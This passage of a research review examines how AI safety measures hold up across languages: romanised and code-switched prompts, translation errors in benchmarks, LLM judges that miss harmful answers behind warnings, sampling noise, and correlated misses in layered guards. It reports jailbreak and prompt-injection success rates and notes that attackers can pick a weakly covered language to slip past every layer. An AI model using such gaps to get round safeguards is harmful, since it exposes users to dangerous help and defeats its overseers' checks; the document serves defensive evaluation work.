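A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request may still not help with it. Across the six models in the first table, the average refusal rate fell from 97% in English to 54% on mixed prompts, while harmful answers rose by only 16 points. Many of the other replies were irrelevant or only commented on the languages.

Kabir and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. The share of appropriate responses fell from 78% in Bangla script to 68% in Latin letters, which looks like a clear loss of safety. But the models complied with 36% of harmful requests in Bangla script and 34% in Latin letters. (Both figures include minor help; between 5% and 22% of responses gave substantial or direct assistance.)

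The models behind those averages changed in opposite directions. Compliance rose from 44% to 53% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 24% to 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5. It fell from 32% to 18% for Cohere's Command A+ and from 40% to 22% for TigerLLM, a model specialised in Bangla.

Command A+ and TigerLLM probably hadn't understood the romanised prompts. Some of the test prompts were offensive but called for an ordinary, helpful reply. Command A+ replied appropriately to 71% of these in Bangla script but 25% in Latin letters, and TigerLLM to only 33% in Latin letters. A developer who looked only at harmful compliance would rank Command A+ as the safest of the six models on romanised Bangla, but a later version that understood the text could comply with more harmful requests.

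*Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) suggests a similar explanation for bias tests in which open models showed little stereotyping in mixed Hindi and English. The models may have had too little training text in that style to learn the stereotypes.

Models also do worse on romanised text in tasks that give them no reason to refuse, which confirms that romanisation impairs understanding. *Script Gap* (2025) asked five models to triage health messages with identical content in native and Latin scripts. Their F1 scores averaged 5.4 points lower in Latin script. On real patients' messages in Nepali, some models lost as much as 24 points. Guard models built on similar language models probably inherit this weakness, which may partly explain why three guards did little better than guessing on romanised Hindi.

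In *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), most models scored below 50% at detecting toxicity in romanised, code-switched text. The instructions were also written in that style, so a model's low score could reflect trouble following the instructions.

### Missing from both training and test data

A dataset's specification can exclude romanised text from the start. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an open input classifier from the company Astroware AI, trained on about 1.2 million records in 46 languages. Language models translated much of the data, following instructions for each language. The Hindi instructions specify Devanagari, the language's usual script, and "never Romanized Hinglish".

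The rule makes sense for producing clean, consistent translations, but it excludes the script used in most of the Hindi WhatsApp messages in the patient data. The HaloGuard report acknowledges that each translated record is in a single language, which leaves Hinglish and Taglish (mixed Tagalog and English) only partly covered.

Test sets often have the same omission. Kabir and colleagues compared their dataset with ten earlier ones, including MultiJail, XSafety and IndicGuard's own data, and only one contained romanised Bangla. A guard trained on Bangla script, such as IndicGuard, can therefore do well on the standard tests without processing any Bangla in Latin letters. The review by Mustafa and Wu showed that the omission extends to other languages.

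Kabir and colleagues measured how much a missing form hurts performance by training the same small classifier on different versions of the same prompts, with identical labels. They scored it by its average F1 across four severity levels.

| Training data | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on code-switched text | Tested on romanised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script only | 87 | 76 | 39 |
| Code-switched only | 81 | 86 | 43 |
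| Romanised only | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| All three | 88 | 88 | 84 |

The high scores overstate the classifier's performance, because the test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts and most of the safe ones were reworded product complaints, which are easy to tell from harmful requests. The gap between forms is harder to dismiss, because only the writing changed. A developer who trained and tested this classifier only in Bangla script would have recorded a score of 87 and had no sign that it could score 39 on another form.

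## Can English-built tests and AI judges detect the gap?

Tests built from English prompts can detect a large safety gap between languages, but they can't reliably measure a small one. A bad translation can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. A list of harms written for English speakers can leave out harms that matter to speakers of other languages. An LLM judge that misreads a language can mark harmful answers as safe, or safe answers as harmful. Each of these problems can hide a real gap or create a false one, and chance alone produces some difference between scores.

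### Errors in translation

MultiJail contains translation errors even though native speakers translated it, which should make it one of the better-translated tests. Zhang and colleagues had three outside native speakers rate its Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts against the English originals. Of the 945 pairs, 40 were poor or unintelligible and another 66 had notable problems, 11% in all. In one prompt, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", and in another, spiking a drink had become stealing it.

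Such an error can distort the result in either direction. If a model explains how to warm a car and the grader correctly marks the reply as harmless, the language looks safer than it is. If the grader counts any helpful reply to a test prompt as a failure, the language looks less safe. In MultiJail, bad translations seem to have made languages look less safe. Poorly translated prompts had an average prompt-by-language gap of 0.58 in the researchers' equation, compared with 0.13 for well-translated ones.

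Severe translation errors were too rare to matter much overall. Correcting every mistranslation would remove some outliers but leave most of the differences in place, since translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-by-language gap. This conclusion is less secure for Swahili and Javanese, which had the most prompts that were unusually hard. No native speaker rated those translations, so the evidence comes from automatic quality scores.

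Some MultiJail prompts were weak tests even in English. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details online, which a model should answer in any language. After native speakers noticed this prompt, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate all 315, and it rated 45 as harmless or mostly harmless. Including such prompts makes the measured gap smaller. If those 45 never produce an unsafe answer, a true gap of 10 points on the other 270 prompts appears as 8.6 points across all 315.

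An accurate translation can also change what a prompt tests. The native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated pairs with extreme gaps and found a cultural mismatch in 12. Some referred to things foreign to the target culture, such as an American racial slur or the FBI. In five, the request sounded less threatening or less specific than in English, or differed in formality. Cultural mismatch is a plausible cause of the outliers, but the sample is too small to establish it.

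*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems in a test conducted by AI safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union. In Malay, a prompt about forging handwriting used a neutral word for copying. Another prompt tested respect for copyright with T.S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", but the Cantonese annotator was applying Canadian law, under which the copyright had already expired.

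Unchecked machine translation is much worse. Mustafa and Wu cite LinguaSafe, a 12-language benchmark that used a language model and human reviewers to refine machine translations. The refinement cut the error rate from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. A chatbot's safeguards can also interfere with translation. When asked to translate another benchmark, SafetyBench, ChatGPT refused some unsafe content and sometimes altered unsafe answers.

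### Harms that the tests leave out

Mustafa and Wu also scored the 27 safety benchmarks in their review on where the harm categories came from. They judged that 12 benchmarks apply a Western list everywhere, eight add local categories to a Western list, and seven derive their categories locally. MultiJail is among the 12. The two raters agreed more closely on this feature than on any other, so these counts are more reliable than the count for dialect and code-switching.

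A locally written test can produce very different results for the same model. FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark, covers values such as harmony and benevolence alongside ordinary safety topics. ChatGPT gave unsafe or policy-violating responses to 53% of FLAMES prompts, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two simpler Chinese-language sets. FLAMES also uses more adversarial prompts, so culture may explain only part of the difference.

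The formality of the prompts also matters. IndoSafety found that models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages. The Farsi prompts in the joint exercise were all formal, although Farsi speakers might well write to a chatbot informally.

Only five of the 27 benchmarks systematically measure how often a system wrongly refuses or flags harmless requests. In their code-switching study, Yoo and colleagues tested a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability. It blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless mixed-language ones, but it could still score very well on a test with only harmful prompts.

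An average across languages can hide a failure that the test recorded in one of them. On RabakBench, a benchmark for Singapore, WildGuard had F1 scores of 79 in Singlish and 2 in Tamil, which average to about 41.

Tests in different languages may also differ in difficulty. In a hate-speech competition, the best system scored higher in Bodo, a low-resource language of north-east India, than in English (0.85 against 0.81). The Bodo items were easier, and annotators agreed on their labels far more often, so the higher score doesn't mean that the systems understood Bodo better than English. Parallel tests such as SEA-SafeguardBench, whose general set has the same requests in every language, avoid most of this problem.

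### Judges that accept a warning

The joint exercise compared LLM judges with people. The institutes translated about 700 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking into nine other languages, producing more than 6,000 new translations. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. A third model, which the report doesn't name, judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators then graded the answers in their own languages. The tests took place by February 2025, so newer judges may do better.

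The judge's labels differed from the human labels in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili, they differed in no more than 5%. According to the human labels, the share of acceptable answers in every language was within about 10 to 15 points of English. In Japanese and Telugu, the disagreement was therefore at least as large as the gap the exercise was meant to measure.

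Those percentages probably overstate the disagreement about harm, because they seem to include cases where the judge and the annotator disagreed only about whether an answer was a refusal. In French, the judge and the annotator agreed on acceptability 97% of the time. The Japanese team published separate counts for 400 prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property.

| Japanese answers (400 per model) | Model 1 | Model 2 |
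|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to humans | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable according to the judge | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Acceptable to both, but only humans saw a refusal | 85 | 74 |

The judge never rejected an answer that the humans had accepted, but it passed 59 of the 111 they rejected. It still ranked the two models correctly, so it could be useful for comparing models in Japanese. Comparing safety across languages is riskier. If a judge caught every harmful answer in English but only half of them in Japanese, a model that was twice as unsafe in Japanese would look equally safe in both.

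The judge and human annotators disagreed most often because an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named person's hair. The answer described what the test required and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, while the human annotator thought it encouraged the test.

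Some of the disagreement must come from different standards of harm rather than from language, because the judge was often reading English. One of the models answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and 62% of the outputs on the 400-prompt Japanese test were in English. When a Telugu prompt asked how to make a deepfake advertisement without permission, one model replied in English with step-by-step instructions and a short section on ethics, and the judge accepted the answer because of that section. Different standards may also explain why Japanese, a well-resourced language, had the highest rate of disagreement.

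The judge made some errors that depended on language. It missed Farsi refusals that began with an explanation, as they often do. It also classified a Swahili answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as not a refusal.

The human labels have weaknesses too. Farsi and Telugu had one annotator each. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they graded the same answer again. The Japanese annotators could see the AI judge's verdicts, which may have influenced their own and made the disagreement look smaller. In Telugu, many answers counted as harmless because they were irrelevant to the question, so a model's poor Telugu made it look safer.

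Some gaps were too large for this level of disagreement to explain. The Japanese team also tested *prompt injection*, in which text in the prompt is written to override the model's earlier instructions, for instance to make it reveal a password. These attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

### Why another study found strong agreement

Zhang and colleagues found much closer agreement between people and GPT-5.2. Two of the researchers graded 300 responses as safe or unsafe and matched the model on 93.2% and 96.6% of them. Since graders who call nearly everything safe will often agree by luck, the team also calculated *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance:

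κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each call 90% of responses safe at random, they will agree on about 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Real graders with the same 90% rate who agree on 82% of responses therefore have a kappa of 0. If they agree on 95%, kappa is 0.13 ÷ 0.18, or 0.72. Zhang and colleagues report overall kappas of 0.80 and 0.83, which is strong agreement.

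The results for each language are less certain. The average kappa was 0.96 in English and a perfect 1.00 in Arabic, Korean and Swahili, but each language had only 30 responses. Native speakers evaluated the responses in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and the team used Google Translate for the other languages. These three languages were among the four with the lowest agreement, at 0.73 for Chinese and Bengali and 0.80 for Thai. The score in Swahili may only mean that the graders agreed about the English translations.

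The judge's instructions probably helped as well. The rubric had a separate grade for responses that refuse but still include some useful details, and the team counted that grade as unsafe. Much of what the judge in the joint exercise missed would fall under this grade, so better instructions might fix part of that problem. GPT-5.2 is also much newer than any model the institutes could have used.

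Even when agreement between judges is high, the choice of judge affects the results. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge raised GPT-4o mini's measured unsafe response rate from 6.6% to 9.7%, and one Grok configuration's from 28.8% to 32.7%. The ranking of the three models tested didn't change, but the 3.1-point increase for GPT-4o mini is as large as many of the differences between languages in commercial models. Judges also disagreed more often on the prompts with the largest language gaps (17.7%) than on the rest (9.8%).

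### Do judges agree with each other?

Using several judges is a common safeguard against one bad judge, but it helps only if they apply similar standards for what is unsafe. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested this with six judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the joint exercise.

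GPT-4o mini wrote answers to 300 requests for regulated advice or automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score, and to 56 requests about subjects such as violence and crime. The team machine-translated the requests and answers from English into five languages and asked each judge whether the answers were safe. The table gives the judges' raw agreement and, in brackets, Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance but works for more than two graders.

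| Language | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| English | 74% (−0.04) | 92% (0.60) |
| Arabic | 79% (−0.01) | 91% (0.60) |
| Hindi | 75% (−0.03) | 90% (0.48) |
| Telugu | 78% (−0.04) | 90% (0.42) |

The table omits French and Farsi because the paper gives them identical figures for advice on all six of its questions, probably through a copying error.

When rating advice, the judges agreed no more often than chance, even in English. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The other judges were more permissive, and better language skills wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

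Language seems to matter more for violence and crime. The judges' raw agreement stayed at about 90% in every language, but their agreement beyond chance fell from 0.60 in English to 0.42 in Telugu. A developer who looked only at raw agreement would miss the decline. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right, and translation errors may explain some of the drop.

Researchers often don't check AI judges in the languages those judges grade. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers, only four of them about safety or toxicity. Researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language in 23 of the papers. Eight papers had no check, and three of those graded text in low-resource languages. One team built a judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. The review also cites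 a 2025 study in which judges' consistency across 25 languages averaged only about 0.3 on a kappa scale. Larger judges and judges with multilingual training were not clearly better.

### How chance creates a worst language

Even with perfect prompts and a perfect judge, some language will score worst. Sabadin and colleagues calculated a 9.2-point gap assuming ten equally served languages, each with 100 cases and a true error rate of 10%.

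The size of this false gap follows from ordinary sampling error. The standard error, which measures how far a result typically strays from the true rate, is:

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points

One language might therefore score 7% and another 13% by luck. With ten languages, the highest and lowest results are on average about 3.1 standard errors apart, which gives the 9.2 points. This gap widens with more languages, because there are more chances of an extreme result, and narrows slowly with more test cases.

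| Cases per language | 2 languages | 10 languages | 20 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 9.2 | 11.1 |
| 400 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 800 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

These figures are based on the assumption that results in different languages are independent. Translated tests use the same prompts in every language, so the results share some chance variation and the false gap should be somewhat smaller.

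The usual margin of error doesn't solve the problem. Researchers often use a *bootstrap*, in which they redraw the test cases at random many times, recalculate the gap each time and report the range that contains 95% of the results. But the best-minus-worst gap can't be negative, so random variation pushes it above zero. In simulations with no true gap, the bootstrap range never included zero. When the true gap was 10 points, the range included the true value only 64% to 76% of the time.

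Sabadin and colleagues recommend a *permutation test* instead. Researchers shuffle the results between languages many times, keeping the number of cases in each language the same, and record the gap after each shuffle. Shuffling removes any real difference between languages, so these gaps come from chance alone. If the gap in the original results is larger than nearly all of them, chance is unlikely to explain it.

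A test needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting that one language has an error rate of 20% when the others have 10%. If that language's error rate is 15%, the test needs about 800. Researchers need this many cases for each category they compare, so a test with ten languages and five kinds of harm would need 10,000 cases to find the larger difference. The joint exercise had at most 100 prompts per language on violent crime. On its smallest set, of 48 prompts, one model gave acceptable answers 91.7% of the time in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one answer.

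Sending each prompt only once adds more noise, and the main results of the joint exercise come from a single run per language. Zhang and colleagues simulated models whose safety depended on one underlying trait. That trait accounted for 24% of the variation in results with one try per prompt and 73% with ten, so they sent each prompt ten times.

### Tests for the most severe risks

The most dangerous uses of AI get the least multilingual testing. According to the Frontier Model Forum, public tests for advanced cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are especially concentrated in English. Multilingual benchmarks tend to cover toxicity, hate speech and child safety instead. The Korean test by Lee and colleagues, which covers weapons, is an exception.

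Translating the English tests would not be enough, because the main question for these risks is how much the model adds to what a user could already do, which can differ between languages. If little technical material exists in a language, the same chatbot answer may help speakers of that language more than it helps English speakers, who could have found the information online. The Forum therefore recommends measuring what people can find through web searches in each language. Local conditions matter too, since advice about biological materials is more dangerous in a country that doesn't control access to them.

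Native-speaking reviewers could catch many of the translation and grading errors described above, but these reviewers are hardest to find for these subjects. Each reviewer needs to know both the language and the relevant science, or work with someone who does. The prompts can contain dangerous information, so testers can't safely send them to an ordinary translation service or annotation platform, and export controls may restrict who can read them.

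No developer can test thousands of languages in depth, so the Forum suggests full testing for a priority group, basic testing for a second group and a minimum standard for low-resource languages. Jailbreak tests should cover more languages, because an attacker can choose any of them. The Forum also recommends validating LLM judges separately in each language, but it doesn't say how many of its members do this.

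It also advises developers to test the model and the finished product separately, so they can tell whether a failure comes from the model or from the classifiers around it. Public benchmarks offer little help in testing the finished product. Of the 27 that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, only one reported validation in a live production system.

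## How likely are all the layers to miss the same prompt?

A harmful prompt gets through a stack only if every layer misses it. In a language where each layer is weak, this can happen far more often than English tests suggest, even if the layers don't tend to miss the same prompts. Researchers have measured how often some pairs of layers miss the same prompt. No published study appears to have counted the prompts that get past refusal training, an input filter and an output filter together in a low-resource language, so any figure for a full stack in such a language is an inference.

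### Two layers and one prompt

When two layers check the same prompt, the chance that both miss it depends on their miss rates, p₁ and p₂, and on φ (phi), the correlation between their misses:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If φ is 0, the misses are independent and the joint miss rate is p₁ times p₂. If φ is positive, the layers tend to miss the same prompts. φ reaches 1 only when they miss exactly the same ones, which requires equal miss rates.

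Suppose two layers each miss 5% of harmful prompts in English and 40% in another language, and their misses are independent within each language. Someone who tested only in English would expect 0.25% of harmful prompts to get past both layers (0.05 × 0.05), but in the other language 16% would (0.40 × 0.40). Each layer is eight times as likely to miss a prompt in that language, and both are 64 times as likely to miss the same one. These numbers are illustrative, and real gaps can be much smaller. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards tend to be slightly weaker outside English.

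Multiplying miss rates that are averaged over languages underestimates how often both layers miss the same prompt. If half the prompts are in each language, each layer misses 22.5% overall, which gives a predicted joint miss rate of 5.1%. The true rate is the average of 0.25% and 16%, or 8.1%. Across all the prompts φ is 0.18, although it is 0 within each language, because a prompt that one layer misses is probably in the weaker language, where the other layer is also likely to miss it.

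The correlation is close to zero if few people write in the weaker language. When that language accounts for 1% of prompts, φ is 0.02 and the joint miss rate is 0.4%, so the two layers would look nearly independent to a developer. But 16% of harmful prompts in that language would still get past both layers, and an attacker can choose to write in it.

The layers may also miss the same prompts within the weaker language. If φ is 0.5 there, the joint miss rate rises from 16% to 28% (0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24). The second layer then stops only 30% of what the first one misses, compared with 60% if the misses were independent.

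OpenAI's moderation service missed all the general Burmese prompts in the Southeast Asian benchmark, so it would add nothing to a stack's protection against them, whatever the other layers do.

### Hard languages and shared errors

Joint misses have two causes in this example. If the layers are independent, the joint miss rate reaches 16% just because the language is hard for both. It rises to 28% only if the layers miss the same prompts within that language more often than they would by chance, perhaps because they learned from the same mislabelled examples.

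Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when they considered protecting critical systems such as flight controls by running several independently written programs at once. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that such programs generally don't fail independently. They defined the difficulty of an input as the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. If two programs come from randomly chosen programmers, the chance that both fail on a random input is:

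joint failure rate = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Failures are independent only if it is zero, meaning every input is equally hard. In the language example, the average difficulty is 0.225. Its square (0.051) and the variance (0.031) add up to the 8.1% calculated above.

The error from assuming independence grows with the number of layers. With two layers, the true rate was 1.6 times the prediction from the averages. With a third layer of the same quality, the prediction is 1.1% and the true rate is 3.2%, almost three times as high. Eckhardt and Lee give a more extreme hypothetical case in which five programs vote on each answer. If the programs failed independently, the vote would be more than 100,000 times as reliable as a single program. When about 1% of inputs are hard for some programmers, it is only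 about 100 times as reliable. These figures don't carry over to safeguards, because a vote fails when most programs are wrong, while a stack fails only when every layer misses. But uneven difficulty has the same kind of effect on both.

Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, explain that if the programmers use different methods, joint failures depend on whether the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. If those inputs are easy for the other method, the programs can fail together less often than independent ones. A guard that is strong in Swahili would therefore be a good partner for a chat model that is weak in it, but such a guard is hard to find if developers train nearly everything on English.

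Popov and Littlewood found that two programs written separately but debugged with the same test cases tend to fail together, because both teams remove the bugs those tests reveal and leave others in place. This happens even on a single fixed input, so differences in difficulty between inputs can't be the cause. They suggest that the same mathematics could describe a shared mistake, such as a wrong instruction given to every team. By analogy, a mislabelled Hausa example in the training data of both a guard and a chat model could teach both to accept the same harmful request. This is an inference from software engineering, since neither paper covers AI safeguards.

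The two causes need different remedies. If a language is hard for every layer, each layer needs to improve in that language, but adding another independent layer also helps. In the example, a third layer would cut the joint miss rate in the weaker language from 16% to 6.4%. If the layers have learned the same errors, another layer trained on the same data will add little, so developers need to correct the data or add a layer trained on different data.

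Sharing data between layers can still be the right choice when good data is scarce. Popov and Littlewood make this point about test cases that are hard to write but easy to run. Using all of them on both programs makes the programs more alike but leaves each with fewer bugs. Suppose a developer has one good set of labelled Swahili examples, and using it in both layers cuts each layer's miss rate from 40% to 15% but raises φ from 0 to 0.5. The joint miss rate still falls from 16% to 8.6%.

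### How much do real safeguards overlap?

Two 2026 studies measured correlated failures in safeguards, though neither varied the language. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older open model. These were a guard model, two probes of the model's internal states, two filters for unusual text, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that compares the model's answers across slightly altered copies of a prompt. The researchers ran automated attacks on each safeguard separately, using the same 100 harmful requests, and recorded which requests succeeded.

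Requests that got past one safeguard tended to get past the others. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that excluded the guard model, φ averaged 0.585. But some requests succeed more easily than others even without added safeguards. Adjusting for this difficulty lowered the average φ to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of the association. No pair was clearly more correlated than two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model, which had a φ of 0.62. The safeguards mostly failed on the same requests because those requests were easier to get answered, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would suggest.

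The 71% figure depends on the model and the attack. The corresponding figure was 34% for Llama 2, which refuses more readily, and 48% for a different attack on Vicuna. These figures
describe harmful requests rather than exact prompts, because the attack adapted its wording to each safeguard. The formula for the joint miss rate applies only when both layers receive the same wording.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the safeguards on 800 shared prompts. One pair had a φ of exactly 1 because neither safeguard had blocked anything, so both results depended entirely on the model's own refusals. A multilingual test could produce the same misleading correlation if two filters are inactive in Burmese. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend testing the model on the same prompts without any safeguards.

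Combining the results for separate safeguards made the stack look better than it was. When the researchers left out the guard model and attacked the other six safeguards one at a time, 47% of attempts succeeded against all six. When they attacked the six as a stack, 57% succeeded. Adding the guard model cut this to 2%, but the full stack refused 83% of harmless requests. The unprotected model refused 8%, and the safeguards tested separately refused 60% between them. Some safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, which affects how the next one behaves, so researchers can't predict the whole stack's performance from separate tests.

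Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured overlap between layers on the same 1,119 inputs. Each input was an action that an AI agent might propose, such as running a command that deletes files, and 560 of them should be blocked. One layer was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in the action's text, and the other four were LLM judges. The table shows two pairs of layers, with a referral to a human reviewer counted as a catch.

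| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an LLM judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two LLM judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge missed about as many actions together as independence would predict. The two judges missed almost five times as many together as independence would predict (φ = 0.43). A DeepSeek judge's misses overlapped with those of other companies' judges about as much as misses overlapped among judges from a single company. Buying a second guard from a different company may therefore add less than its accuracy alone suggests.

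Improving one layer doesn't always improve the stack either. Yang added a set of rules that cut the rule layer's miss rate by about a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed. Similarly, a guard could score better in Swahili without lowering the joint miss rate if it learned to catch only the prompts that other layers already stop.

Difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess overlap, depending on how Yang estimated it and whether a referral counted as a catch. This range is too wide to show how much of the overlap came from hard cases rather than shared errors.

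There is also reason for some caution about the near-independence of rules and judges. Yang developed the rule layer, and all three main datasets come from the same project. On another team's dataset of risky code, the rule–judge pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. None of these tests included an attacker trying to evade the layers.

Rules that match computer commands might help in a multilingual stack, because the command stays the same whether the user writes in English or Amharic. Rules that look for English words in a chat message would lack this advantage.

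### Joint misses outside English

Meta came closest to measuring a full stack when it tested Llama Guard 3 on both the inputs and outputs of its own model. The second check helped much less in Thai than in English. Meta published only relative reductions, so the rate at which the model and both checks all miss the same prompt is unknown.

The Southeast Asian benchmark has enough data to calculate φ for the same guard's two checks. When both the prompt and the response were harmful, the guard missed both in 25% of cases. Independent checks with the same miss rates (29% and 41%) would have missed both in 12%, so φ is about 0.59. This figure pools all the languages, so it can't separate the effect of weak languages from any overlap within each language.

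Atil and colleagues provide better evidence on individual languages. They added a self-check by instructing the model to judge whether its own answer is harmful. The table shows GPT-4o's results on 200 harmful requests per language, using the jailbreak tuned against that model. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Language | Unsafe answers without self-check | Unsafe answers with self-check | Share remaining |
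|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30 | 1 | 3% |
| German | 61 | 4 | 7% |
| Telugu | 77 | 6 | 8% |
| Swahili | 75 | 7 | 9% |
| Bengali | 164 | 50 | 30% |

Of the ten languages tested, Bengali had both the most unsafe answers and the least effective self-check. Before the self-check, GPT-4o gave five to six times as many unsafe answers in Bengali as in English. Afterwards it gave 50 times as many, although that ratio is based on only one remaining unsafe answer in English. On AdvBench, the self-check was again least effective in Bengali, where about 24% of the unsafe answers remained, compared with none in English.

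The other models show that a second layer doesn't have to share the first one's weak languages. With Claude Sonnet 4, the self-check eliminated all 95 unsafe answers in Swahili. With Llama 3.1 70B, it had almost no effect in Bengali and raised the unsafe response rate in English from 47.5% to 84.5%. Across all the tests, unsafe response rates before and after the self-check correlated at 0.88. Atil and colleagues conclude that less safe languages remain less safe, but the correlation probably also reflects differences between models and attacks.

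*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a full measurement for low-resource languages. Its dataset has about 2,000 prompts for each of ten African languages, including Hausa, Twi and Wolof, and an English version of every prompt. A language model wrote the prompts in English about situations in particular African countries. Native speakers labelled them as safe or unsafe and corrected the machine translations. The team tested both guards and chat models on the dataset.

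Both the guards and the chat models were often weaker in the African languages. WildGuard and the Llama Guard models tended to miss harm, while other guards more often flagged safe prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol graded how well the chat models' answers handled safety, from 0 to 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 in English and 32 in the African languages, and Gemma 4 31B scored 88 and 69. GPT-5.6 Luna hardly changed, at 99 and 97, so it could still protect users in Hausa or Twi when the guard in front of it misses a lot of harm.

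A stack of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama Guard probably has a much higher joint miss rate in these languages than in English. But the main results cover each layer separately, so they only set limits on the joint rate and don't show how many prompts got past both. If a guard misses 40% of a set of harmful prompts and a model answers 40% of the same set, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

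Llama's low safety score is also an unreliable measure of how often it gives dangerous help. Its score for language quality fell from 74 in English to 8 in the African languages, and Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help only because their replies were garbled or incomplete. If a harmful Twi prompt gets past the guard and the model gives an unusable reply, both layers have missed the prompt, but the user gets no dangerous help.

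## Does translating the training data, or the prompt, close the gap?

Translation closes part of the gap. It works best for general harms, such as theft or fraud, in languages that machine translators handle well. It helps less with slang and local taboos, and in one test in Tamil, translated training data made a classifier much worse. Screening a translation of the user's message also looks promising, but every guard that reads that translation then depends on the same translator.

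### From an English dataset to a guard for 17 languages

Developers usually rely on label projection. They machine-translate a labelled English safety dataset, discard translations that look wrong, train a guard on the rest and test it on a translated test set.

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) started with the labelled English dataset behind WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o added categories of harm, such as hate or non-violent crime, and a larger Llama model resolved cases where their labels differed. Two open translation models then translated the training set into 16 other languages, producing 1.47 million examples in total. Each translation kept the labels of its English original.

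The team added about 430,000 real conversations between people and chatbots in these languages and had GPT-4o label them directly. They then trained three open language models on the combined data, the largest with 8 billion parameters. To build the test set, they had GPT-4o translate WildGuard's 1,725 test items, then critique and revise its translations.

Translation quality depended heavily on the translator and the kind of text. Kumar and colleagues used TowerInstruct for nine languages, and GPT-4o rated 70% to 89% of its prompt translations in each language as entirely correct, but only 28% to 48% of its translations of chatbot responses. In Hindi, which TowerInstruct doesn't support, 98% of its prompt translations were bad, compared with 4% for the other translator. The team used the other translator for Hindi, but a developer who used TowerInstruct for every language could have ruined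 the Hindi data without noticing.

Developers also need to translate harmless examples. If the only Thai text in the training data is harmful, a guard may learn to flag text just because it is in Thai script. The training data for *HaloGuard 1.0* therefore includes both safe and unsafe examples in each language.

### What PolyGuard gained

On its own multilingual test, the best PolyGuard model had an F1 score of 87 for harmful prompts, compared with 68 for Llama Guard 3. For harmful responses, the scores were 74 and 66. PolyGuard had an advantage because its training and test data came from the same English project.

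MultiJail is a more independent test. PolyGuard scored 94 on it in English and 86 in the other languages, while Llama Guard 3 scored 80 and 78. PolyGuard did better on both, but its gap was wider. One likely reason is that MultiJail includes Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which PolyGuard's training data doesn't cover. Kumar and colleagues left out low-resource languages because they lacked language models that could translate into them well enough.

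Human annotators checked 50 items in each of the 16 languages, with three people per item. They rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average. Their majority labels for the English texts and the translations agreed almost perfectly, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, though it was only 0.76 for Japanese.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people labelled the English text and its translation and could easily carry a judgement from one to the other. They agreed much less with each other about what was harmful (0.46). The samples were also small, and an error that affects 2% of translations would appear about once in 50 items.

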